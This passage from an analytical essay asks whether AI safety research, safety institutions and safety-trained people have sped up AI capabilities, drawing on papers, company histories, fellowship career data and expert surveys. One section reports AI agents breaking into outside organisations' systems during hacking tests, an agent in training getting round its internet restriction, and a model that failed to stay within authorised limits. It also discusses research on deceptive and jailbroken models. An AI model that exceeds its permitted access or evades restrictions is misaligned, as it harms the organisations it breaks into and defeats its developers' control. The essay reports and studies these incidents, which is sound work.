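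This does not show what happened at OpenAI, which has published little detail about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. Lightman and several of his co-authors later worked on o1, and their experience from the earlier project may have been more useful than its method. DeepSeek also borrowed directly from the project by testing R1 on the same 500 maths problems.

Google DeepMind had compared the two kinds of supervision six months before OpenAI, on simpler maths problems. Both led to about the same number of correct answers, though supervising the steps produced better reasoning. So OpenAI's version was probably replaceable. As with RLHF, though, the most obvious alternative source of the idea was also in the safety community, since Irving was one of the DeepMind authors.

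### Ngo's test for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is a difficult case because better supervision is also better training. Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) offers a way to divide the work, using three abilities from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. The abilities are generating an answer, judging whether it is good, and explaining its faults so that a person can see them.

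Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of programming problems. When it compares a right and a wrong program, it picks the right one nine times out of ten. If it writes two independent programs for each problem, both are right 36 per cent of the time and exactly one is right 48 per cent of the time. Choosing the program that it judges better therefore gives:

**0.36 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.79**

The model now solves 79 per cent of the problems, although it has learned nothing new about programming. A developer can then train it on the programs it chose, so that it writes programs of that quality on the first attempt. This narrows the gap between the model's ability to write programs and its ability to judge them. Ngo calls such an advance dual-purpose and thinks whether it is good depends on one's other views.

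Suppose that the same model can detect a faulty program but can explain the fault to a person only half the time. Ngo says that closing this gap, by training the model to give correct explanations that people can follow, should "definitely be seen as an alignment advance". People then learn about faults the model could already detect, while the model's success rate stays at 79 per cent.

The test is useful because a researcher can apply it before starting a project, but "definitely" goes too far. Better explanations help people correct training data, as when the critic models mentioned earlier found errors in examples for ChatGPT. They also help engineers review code faster, and review was a bottleneck at Anthropic. Ngo himself hoped that companies would adopt scalable oversight widely, as they had adopted RLHF, for instance to stop models from making things up. Wide adoption would increase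 the safety benefit but also make the products more valuable.

Saunders and colleagues found that training models to write critiques improved both oversight and capability. The critiques helped people find about 50% more faults in summaries, and the largest models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries. The researchers saw no clear sign that making models larger would by itself close the gap between their ability to judge work and their ability to explain its faults. If that is still true, a researcher who works on explanations is harder to replace than one who works on judging, since companies have strong reasons to improve a model's judgement anyway.

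### Safety tests as targets

A safety team that wants to know when models become dangerous needs tests of what they can do. Once the team publishes a good test, capabilities researchers can use it to measure their progress.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known example. The original SWE-bench, which academics led by a group at Princeton released in 2023, measures whether models can fix real problems in open-source software by running each project's own tests. OpenAI tracked such skills under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, because a model that can do software engineering by itself may also be able to act independently in dangerous ways. OpenAI found that many of the problems were vague or had tests that rejected correct solutions, so models looked weaker than they were. In 2024 it hired 93 programmers to check 1,699 problems and published a set of 500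 that had passed.

The safety motive was sound, since underestimating a model's programming ability could lead a company to release a dangerous model. But customers care about that ability too. GPT-4o solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the best software available at the time, about twice its score on the original SWE-bench. Other companies soon put their Verified scores at the top of product announcements, and by the end of 2025 Anthropic was advertising a score above 80 per cent.

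Probably little of that rise came from the test itself. Coding assistants were already a large business, companies had their own private tests, and the original SWE-bench was already a popular target. OpenAI's corrections made the scores more trustworthy, which may have kept other teams from wasting some effort on misleading results. Copying the format could have a larger effect, because problems with an automatic check can be used for training as well as testing, and reinforcement learning needs a great many of them.

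MLE-bench, which OpenAI's Preparedness team published a few weeks later, uses 75 machine-learning competitions to test AI agents on skills closer to those that would speed up AI research. OpenAI wanted to know when agents could improve AI by themselves, but Microsoft later advertised that its research agent ranked first on the benchmark. Tests of knowledge about biological weapons have not become targets like this, because no company wants to boast of a high score. So the side effects of an evaluation depend largely on whether customers would pay for the skill it measures. Evaluators who test a marketable skill can still report the results without releasing the problems.

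### Automated alignment research

A good test is even more useful to an AI agent than to a person, because the agent can try hundreds of methods and keep the one that scores best. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this task to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They hope automation will help safety research keep pace with capabilities.

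The agents worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Four agents first surveyed the literature on a fault. Five others then proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and posted the code and results where the others could build on them. This continued for up to 48 hours. To score a method on one benchmark, the team calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result it had covered:

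**share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)**

A model that goes from 40 to 91 per cent honest answers gains 51 of the 60 points it was missing, which closes 85 per cent of the gap. The team combined the benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark got no credit for improving the others. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check that the improvement was general.

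Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. On deception they averaged 85 per cent, against 20 per cent for methods proposed by experienced safety researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Each agent's figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so they would be worth using even if their advantage were much smaller.

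Chen and colleagues did not test whether such a system would also speed up capabilities research, which is the important question for timelines. They rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions, but a method that raised those scores would have passed. Their results therefore show that the agents could improve safety without much measured damage to capabilities, but not that the agents left capabilities unchanged.

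Little in the design is specific to safety. If someone replaced the deception benchmarks with programming problems and rewrote the agents' instructions, the same loop would search for ways to improve a model's programming. Anthropic has released the software, so anyone can try this. Chen and colleagues also learned how to organise a team of agents. Removing the shared forum reduced progress on sycophancy by about 6 percentage points and removing the literature survey reduced it by nearly 9, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. They ran each version only once, but such lessons would apply to any research with a clear score.

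Capabilities research may well benefit more from automation, because more of its results can be clearly scored. Anthropic concluded from an earlier experiment that automated research is already practical when the outcome can be graded, and that designing the right tests has become the main bottleneck for alignment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, explains why many alignment problems don't fit this pattern. When people have to judge the work themselves, training pushes agents towards the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents' mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and agents with the same training may all make the same mistakes. Timing a model shows whether an attempt to make it faster has failed, but a faulty argument that a model is safe can go undetected for a long time.

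Chen and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because serious failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing capabilities can be slow too, since it takes a week to confirm that a model can do a week's work. But a developer can learn a good deal from how far the model gets in a day, while a patiently deceptive model may show no sign of deception in that time.

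This advantage can shrink quickly. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimated that better tools for directing agents could make the team's work three to five times as fast as a year earlier. Two months later, the estimate for the team's current work was only 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so each experiment took hours and the results were harder to interpret. The tasks agents could take over were running experiments and comparing numbers, which capabilities researchers need just as much.

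Publishing one such system probably does little additional harm. Frontier companies already use agents in their own research, so they have little need for a method from a safety paper. Smaller groups might gain more, but they have less influence on when powerful AI arrives. The risk would be greater if safety researchers solved a problem that still limits the companies' agents. One such problem is how to check research that has no clear score, which is also the problem alignment researchers most need to solve.

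### A line of work with no visible spillover

Alignment theorists look for formal ways to reason about advanced AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed Garrabrant induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They wanted to understand how an ideal reasoner would handle uncertainty about its own conclusions. The known algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and no company is known to have improved a model with it.

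In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo writes that alignment theory often seems disconnected from modern machine learning. He defends it by pointing out that the movements of the stars once seemed unconnected with life on earth. If he is right, a theory that has no effect on capabilities today may have one later. He is also not optimistic that any current direction will succeed. Theory is therefore a safe choice for someone who wants to avoid speeding up AI, but its record gives little reason to expect a large safety benefit.

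### How strong the causal evidence is

The cases below run from the strongest evidence that safety work caused a gain in capabilities to the weakest.

| Case | Who used it for capabilities | Would it have come anyway? | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Academics who designed H3 and Hyena | Probably, perhaps some months later | Strong for the two architectures, weak for frontier models |
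| Process supervision | OpenAI, to choose between answers to maths problems | Probably, though DeepMind's version also involved safety researchers | Strong for ranking answers, weak for later reasoning models |
| Models that write critiques | OpenAI, to improve summaries and find errors in training data | Judging, very likely; explaining, less so | Moderate for those uses, with no figure for the effect on progress |
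| SWE-bench Verified | Companies that sell coding models | Very likely, since the original benchmark was already popular | Strong that companies used it, weak that it sped them up |
| Automated alignment research | No known case | Very likely, since companies already automate their research | Weak: the method looks transferable, but Chen and colleagues did not test this |
| Alignment theory | No known case | Not applicable | None |

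## What company histories and career records show about talent and attention

People can affect AI timelines in ways that a published method can't, because they start companies, persuade investors and change jobs. Company histories show how much worry about AI helped create the companies that now lead the field, and career records show how many people who trained for safety work ended up making AI more capable.

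### DeepMind's first investor

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, but he started out wanting it to arrive sooner. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to build superhuman AI, and came to see it as a threat over the next few years. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces Yudkowsky's influence on one of DeepMind's founders and on the investor Peter Thiel's early bets on AI. Some of the attention that people now blame on warnings may therefore have come from Yudkowsky's earlier enthusiasm.

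In 2010 two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco organised by Yudkowsky's institute. According to *Ego, Fear and Money*, a New York Times history published in 2023, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house, and Thiel's fund later invested £1.4 million in DeepMind. Alton's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping introduce the founders to their first funder.

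Hassabis and Legg would probably have tried to build AGI without him. Hassabis had already run a video-games company, and Legg has traced his interest in AGI to a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Without Thiel, though, they would have struggled to raise money in 2010 for a company with no product. Two years later it would have been easier, because a neural network from the University of Toronto won a well-known image-recognition contest and large companies began to compete for people who could build such systems. So the introduction may have given DeepMind a head start of a year or two. It did less for the field, since Google had already begun its own deep-learning project in 2011.

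### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, did not trust Google with the technology. In a February 2015 blog post, part of a series, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked several people for reading drafts of the series, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute.

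In an email to Musk that May, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI with several others in December. Altman's reasoning is an early example of the replaceability argument that Ngo considers circular.

Altman also had influences other than safety. Hagey reports that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation steered Altman towards "hard tech", including AI, and that the two discussed DeepMind's progress. With that interest and those contacts, Altman might have started an AI company without ever reading about the risks. But that company would probably not have begun as a charity, and OpenAI's promise to put humanity's interests first helped it recruit researchers whom Google could pay far more.

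In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the same post, he credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

Altman's account is first-hand, but he had reasons to exaggerate. Yudkowsky was one of his harshest critics, and Smoking Robot describes the post as Altman firing back. Altman also thought that faster progress could be good, and added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. The remark about DeepMind fits the other accounts. Only Altman and his co-founders can know how much Yudkowsky mattered to OpenAI, but Altman's 2015 writing makes it believable that he did. The comparison with "anyone else" is hard to defend because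 the candidates include the inventors of the transformer and the builders of modern AI chips. Yudkowsky has blamed OpenAI's launch for destroying an early spirit of cooperation between researchers.

### What Open Philanthropy's grant bought

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money, since donors had pledged OpenAI $1 billion.

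OpenAI never received most of that billion. It later put the total donations to its charity at about $130.5 million, so the grant made up 23 per cent of them. Still, the grant probably didn't decide whether OpenAI survived. When Musk stopped giving in 2018, other rich donors stepped in, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times the size of the grant. The grant may have mattered more as an endorsement that made OpenAI seem a respectable place to work to people who worried about AI, though nobody has measured that effect.

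Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The safety-minded directors had the formal power to remove Altman but could not make the decision last when employees and investors opposed it.

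### Anthropic's founders and funders

Of the three companies, Anthropic owes the most to concern about AI risk. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded work on AI risk for years, led the first investment round of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was also a large donor to such work at the time, led the second round of $580 million in 2022. His companies supplied about $500 million of it, or 71 per cent of the $704 million raised in the two rounds. Ordinary investors might have backed a team that had built GPT-3, but probably on stricter commercial terms.

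In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had to avoid letting research motivated by safety accelerate the deployment of dangerous technologies. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If a release that summer would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by three to five months, which is as long as the upper end of Habryka's estimate of how much ChatGPT brought AGI forward. However, a chatbot from an unknown company might have gone unnoticed.

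Anthropic's restraint ended in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as ahead of the competition. Branwen and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor who also funds Open Philanthropy, had both believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic would not release models better than its rivals'. Some employees have since described the earlier caution as a priority at the time, not a promise. Either way, people who had supported the company because they expected it to stay behind the frontier were now supporting one of the leaders.

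### Would the race have started without them?

OpenAI was founded partly in response to DeepMind, and Anthropic partly in response to OpenAI. If Thiel had never met Hassabis, DeepMind might not have existed for Google to buy, and Musk and Altman might not have become alarmed enough to act. But because the foundings are linked, adding up the companies' separate effects would count some of the acceleration two or three times.

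OpenAI's founding probably mattered most for timelines. Without it, most of its researchers would have worked elsewhere, many at Google, which had more computing power and invented the transformer. Yet Google kept its early chatbots from the public, and by Hao's account neither Google nor Meta committed to giant models until ChatGPT appeared. So without OpenAI, the race could plausibly have been delayed by a year or more. Anthropic's effect was probably smaller, because its founders were already building large models at OpenAI. Their departure added a competitor and drew in new capital, but it also took experienced people away from OpenAI, which was then in the lead.

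This history dominated the debate that followed *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Capacity-building means recruiting and training people for a field. One critic argued that capacity-building has probably done great harm so far if the three companies count as its results. Habryka replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with the public understanding of AI risk that grew alongside them. That is a fair point about the movement's overall effect, but it doesn't change how much the movement sped up AI.

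### Where people trained in safety go

The best records come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers for about three months. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed all participants in its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 people, or 46 per cent, replied. A MATS report from December 2024 followed a smaller group who had stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. The report's percentages are consistent with a group of 18 people.

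More recent figures cover more people in less detail. MATS stated in a recruitment notice for 2026 how many of its pre-2025 alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and a MATS staff member has put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at eight to one. Someone else reviewed the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, in 2025. A separate follow-up covers 342 people who took an introductory online course in 2022.

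| Record | People | Safety work | Capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | 78% (49% in jobs or internships, 29% independent) | 1.4%, or 4.1% with two late replies |
| MATS extension, 2024 | About 18 | 61% full time, 22% partly | Not counted |
| MATS alumni from before 2025 | Not stated | 80% | About 10%, from the ratio of eight to one |
| Nine fellowships, 2025 | 647 | No firm figure | 4.5% at frontier companies and not on a safety team |
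| Introductory course, 2022 | 342 | 37% full time | Not counted |

These estimates all suggest that most fellowship alumni go into safety work and few into capabilities, but the share going into capabilities ranges from about one in seventy to one in ten. The highest estimate comes from MATS's own tracking, so it's hard to dismiss as a critic's guess. Part of the rise since 2024 may be real, if people start in safety and move to capabilities later, and part may come from counting alumni who didn't answer the survey.

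The records can't show how many of these careers the programmes caused. Of the people from the online course who now work on safety, 105 were not doing so before. Twenty of them had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organisers concluded that most of these 20 would not otherwise be in the field. The other 85 already hoped to work on safety and mainly got there sooner. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a larger survey by Coefficient Giving, in which over 60 per cent of several hundred people in AI safety named a particular field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. That survey covered only people who were in the field at the time, so it would have missed anyone whom a course inspired to train models at OpenAI instead.

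In May 2023 MATS called it a real and important concern that programmes like its own might encourage people who end up furthering capabilities. A common defence is that such programmes still lower the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, because safety grows by 50 per cent and capabilities by only 5 per cent.

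Even with the better ratio, and with a at 0.15, the extra 500 capabilities researchers would bring powerful AI forward by 1,000 × 0.15 × 500 / 10,000 = 7.5 days, before any reduction for replaceability. Whether 500 more safety researchers are worth that week is a separate judgement. The same MATS staff member thought that one typical new safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though he did not think 10 was a crazy figure. On either number, a ratio of eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher looks excellent, but both numbers are opinions about how useful safety research is and don't come from career data.

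### What the records miss

Non-response is the easiest gap to reason about. If the 72 people who replied were 46 per cent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all and 85 did not reply. Someone who has moved to a capabilities team has less reason to answer a safety programme's survey, and may find it awkward. If 4 per cent of those who replied work on capabilities and 20 per cent of the rest do, then about one in eight of all alumni work on capabilities, which is close to what MATS's later tracking implies.

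Later surveys have not solved the problem. MATS ran one in 2025 that received 123 replies, but successful and engaged alumni are heavily over-represented, according to an unsigned analysis of the results. Carelessly defined categories also make the analysis's employment figures unreliable. Added up across its table, 95 per cent of respondents work at an AI safety organisation and 81 per cent at a frontier lab, which can hardly both be true unless some employers count as both.

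Job labels are an even worse guide to what people work on. In the 2024 survey, MATS counted most people on frontier companies' safety teams under alignment because they ticked that box. Three alumni, including late respondents, ticked capabilities. By their own descriptions, which MATS lists, two were doing pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work, and the third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. The capabilities category therefore included someone few people would call a capabilities researcher, but would exclude a safety team member who ticked alignment and spent most of the week making a coding assistant more reliable. Public profiles are no better, since frontier companies give much of their research staff the same title, "member of technical staff".

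No survey covers what a safety hire's colleagues did with the time the hire saved them. If ten alumni take over reliability work that a company would have done anyway, they free ten engineers to work on capabilities, but they appear in the records as ten successes for safety. A purely commercial company might not study whether models deceive their supervisors, so a team that does this may not free any engineers for capabilities work.

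A safety reputation also attracts people who never attended a safety programme. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its 2025 report on technology workers that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Pay and products may explain some of that. A move between two frontier companies changes timelines little, because it adds nobody to the total workforce. Recruits have more effect on timelines if they would have worked outside AI had no company offered them a job they could feel good about, but there are no figures for how many such recruits there are.

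The people entering the programmes are changing too. Simon Lermen, who took part in two MATS cohorts, thought that most participants in the later one were very concerned about extinction, but he met some who seemed never to have considered it. He also quotes Habryka's harsher judgement that half of the participants can't explain by the end why AI might be an existential risk. One person replied to Lermen that people who understood the arguments would be much less likely to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Another answered that a person doesn't have to fear extinction to build useful tools for safety research. Both may be right, but motivation matters most after the fellowship, when the highest salaries are in capabilities. If newer cohorts have stronger technical skills and weaker convictions, more of their members will leave safety than surveys of older cohorts suggest.

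Most of the people in the 2024 extension hoped to work at a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had done so by December. Some alumni have few options, as 17 per cent of the group had not yet found a job. Programmes can therefore increase the number of people seeking jobs at these companies without adding much to their staff, at least while applicants far outnumber posts.

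### Epoch AI and Mechanize

A count of careers gives a company's founder the same weight as a junior engineer, so it would badly misrepresent what happened at Epoch AI in April 2025. Epoch, the research institute behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, studies trends in AI, and money meant to reduce AI risks had paid for much of its work. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, left with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to start Mechanize, a company whose declared aim is to automate all work.

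Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise tasks and receive automatic grades. Frontier companies need such environments for reinforcement learning, and TechCrunch reported that September that Anthropic was already working with Mechanize. The founders had spent years studying what limits AI progress, and the safety field had helped provide their salaries, data and contacts. They then sold a product meant to ease one of those limits.

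People in AI safety found the case painful partly because it seemed to fit a pattern. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS called for more people to start organisations. A commenter asked in response whether the field's main examples of founders were the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, with Mechanize next.

Mechanize isn't a clear case of safety training gone wrong. Barnett had argued in 2023 against a pause in AI development, so the founders did not all abandon a belief that faster AI was dangerous. Mechanize's contribution is also fairly replaceable, since several other companies were selling training environments by 2025 and frontier companies were building their own. The founders maintain that full automation will come whoever works on it. Epoch gave them career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that made investors listen. A funder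 who pays for neutral research on AI progress can't control how the researchers later use that career capital.

### When safety work slows a company down

Safety staff can delay AI as well as hasten it. The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

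Anthropic found that its models, too, had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, then all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press connected the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The ban on tool use matters for timelines because agents can't write and run code without tools, so it also interrupts AI's work on improving AI.

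A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the strongest evidence that safety work has influence, because the public had seen no accident with that model. People had to design a test that could reveal the fault and persuade the company to act on the result. After the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, even a company with no interest in alignment would have faced pressure from lawyers, customers and politicians to stop.

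It is uncertain how much time these pauses gained. If OpenAI does a fifth of the work at the frontier, halting all its work for two weeks would delay the field by 14 / 5 = 2.8 days. The August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training, and staff could prepare experiments to run later, so the real delay was probably shorter. It could be longer if OpenAI was so far ahead that the arrival of powerful AI depended on its progress alone. Shelving a release costs revenue and may discourage investors, but a company can keep developing a model it doesn't sell. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the September pause has no set length.

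Employees have also tried to slow the whole industry. In July 2026 a group of them published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei wrote an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Neither man promised that his company would slow down alone, and METR's outside review of Anthropic found no slowdown. The letter may have helped make the idea of pacing respectable, but the hacking incidents in the same months would have increased support for it anyway.

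### People compared with techniques

If *a* is 0.15 and the workforce is 25,000, the earlier formula gives 26 seconds for an average safety researcher and about 4.3 minutes for an average capabilities researcher. Suppose that of every 100 people who finish a programme like MATS, 80 work on safety and 10 on capabilities. The 10 in capabilities then speed up AI slightly more in total than the 80 in safety, by 43 minutes compared with 35.

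MATS counted 446 fellows when it recruited for summer 2026. At 78 minutes per hundred fellows, they would together shorten AI timelines by just under 6 hours. If 30 of every 80 safety researchers worked at frontier companies, and each of those 30 freed one colleague for capabilities work, the total would rise to about 14 hours. A pause that delayed the field by one day would outweigh either figure if alumni of such programmes were responsible for it. But they would deserve only part of the credit, and perhaps none if an accident forced the company to pause.

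A technique that becomes part of every product can shorten AI timelines more than a whole training programme does. Habryka's figure for RLHF is more than a hundred times the 6 hours for MATS's fellows, and even Christiano's estimate for his own work is several times those 6 hours. Such techniques are rare, though, and a typical one doesn't shorten timelines at all, while a typical trainee shortens them very little.

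Founders and their funders are the exception. Suppose that OpenAI's existence brought powerful AI forward by a year, and that there was a 20% chance that neither OpenAI nor anything like it would have appeared without the worry about AI risk. That worry would then have brought powerful AI forward by an expected 73 days, more than Habryka's minimum estimate for RLHF. Both inputs are guesses, and if OpenAI's effect was three months instead of a year, the expected effect falls to 18 days. The estimate also overlaps with the one for RLHF, because OpenAI developed the method and released the product that made it famous. Judging by the company histories, the effect through people has probably been larger than the effect through techniques, but it came from perhaps a few dozen founders, investors and early advocates.

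That part of the effect would be hard to repeat. In 2010 an introduction at a party could win AGI funding from an investor who would not otherwise have provided it, and in 2015 a handful of worried people could start a leading laboratory with donations. Investors no longer need a warning about superintelligence to notice AI. Kidd points out that frontier companies kept growing fast while many in AI safety were debating whether their field should grow. A new course or fellowship now adds a few people to companies that would have been hiring anyway. Someone could still start another company like Mechanize, but it would be one of many suppliers.

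## What experts say, and whether sooner is worse

If someone's work brings AI forward by an hour or a day, the harm it does depends on what people would have done with that time. Experts disagree about this even when they agree that safety work has side effects.

### The 80,000 Hours consultation

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take jobs that also advance capabilities. It chose the people it thought best informed, knowing that their views varied. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers almost unedited in *Anonymous advice*. The page is undated, but one reply treats GPT-4 as still to come, so that reply probably dates from before March 2023.

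The experts wrote freely instead of choosing from a list, so any tally of their answers depends partly on interpretation. The tally here sorts the experts by their default advice.

| Advice on work that advances capabilities | Experts | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Often worth doing | 1, 2, 8, 10 | One person adds little to capabilities, and gains skills, influence or a better understanding of safety |
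| Depends on the work or the person | 4, 6, 11 | Large considerations on both sides; publication and relations between companies matter |
| Avoid by default | 3, 5, 7, 9 | Capabilities are already ahead of alignment, and time is short |

Two of the four favourable replies are borderline. Expert 2 discussed only safety research entangled with capabilities, and Expert 1 supported technical jobs at AI companies but not raising money or creating hype for them. If both moved to the middle group, the tally would be two, five and four.

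The even split is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think, because 80,000 Hours sought out disagreement. It also doesn't show the balance among the 22. If four of the 11 who replied were opposed, between four and 15 of the 22 could be opposed, or 18 to 68 per cent. Anonymity may have made the experts more candid, but readers can't check who worked for a frontier company. The question was about jobs, so someone who opposed capabilities jobs could still accept side effects from alignment research. Expert 9, one of the opponents, wrote that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities.

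None of the 11 experts argued that bringing AGI forward would be good overall, and eight treated it as a downside. Expert 10 thought people worry about it too much but still called it bad, all else being equal. This agreement is more informative because the experts were chosen for their differences.

Much of the disagreement was about how much one person speeds up AI progress. Expert 8 pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the field by 1/6,000. Expert 9 thought that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large part of total progress. In the earlier formula, they disagree about q. Someone twenty times as productive as the average author would add 1/300.

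### Larger surveys

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) describe their company AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers. The researchers generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities. They also doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment, so this view did not come from thinking the problem was nearly solved. But most did not expect AGI within five years, and someone who expects it in two might answer differently.

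The sample also leaves out people who decided that alignment research does more harm than good and so left the field or never entered it. One person who abandoned the questionnaire doubted that a little-known commercial company could attract a representative group. AE Studio replied that many participants were funded researchers from established organisations.

In a more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 AI experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Only 17 per cent agreed that "safety work often slows progress and wastes time", and the average rating was 2.17. Safety researchers averaged 2.14, between academics and engineers. Few of the experts, then, think safety work often slows AI down, but that doesn't mean they think it speeds AI up. The statement also combines slowing progress with wasting time, so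 someone who thinks safety work slows progress for good reason would probably reject it.

### Serial time

The main argument that sooner is worse concerns serial time. Expert 3 imagines a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and supposes that somebody will destroy the world with AGI five years after it is invented. Researchers can solve half of the problem in those five years, so they must solve the other half beforehand, which takes ten years. If AGI arrives in eight years, they will have solved only 40 per cent beforehand and will fail with 10 per cent unsolved. Each year sooner that AGI arrives leaves another 5 per cent unsolved.

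Nate Soares makes a similar case against researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his toy model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if the same research completes all 900 years of the divisible work.

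Soares expects theoretical work to be the slow part. He argues that fields in mathematics and physics often had to wait for a new generation to replace subtly mistaken concepts. The work of observing how current models behave is easier to divide among researchers. He is therefore more willing to accept side effects from theory, as long as researchers don't publish large advances that could shorten timelines.

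The result depends on the choice of 26 years. The extra two years would make no difference if AGI were 10 years away, because the 25-year pieces would remain unfinished either way, or if it were 40 years away, because researchers would finish them either way. But nobody knows the date, so even a small acceleration reduces the chance of success. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, each day of acceleration would reduce the chance of finishing by about one in 18,000.

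If Irving is right that superintelligence is two to three years away, nobody will finish a 25-year problem in time unless governments hold AI back for decades or AI does much of the thinking. A system that thought thirty times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in ten months. But people would still have to judge whether its theory was right, which is much harder than scoring the measurable faults that Chen and colleagues assigned to their agents. That team also didn't test whether the agents' improvements last when a model goes through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

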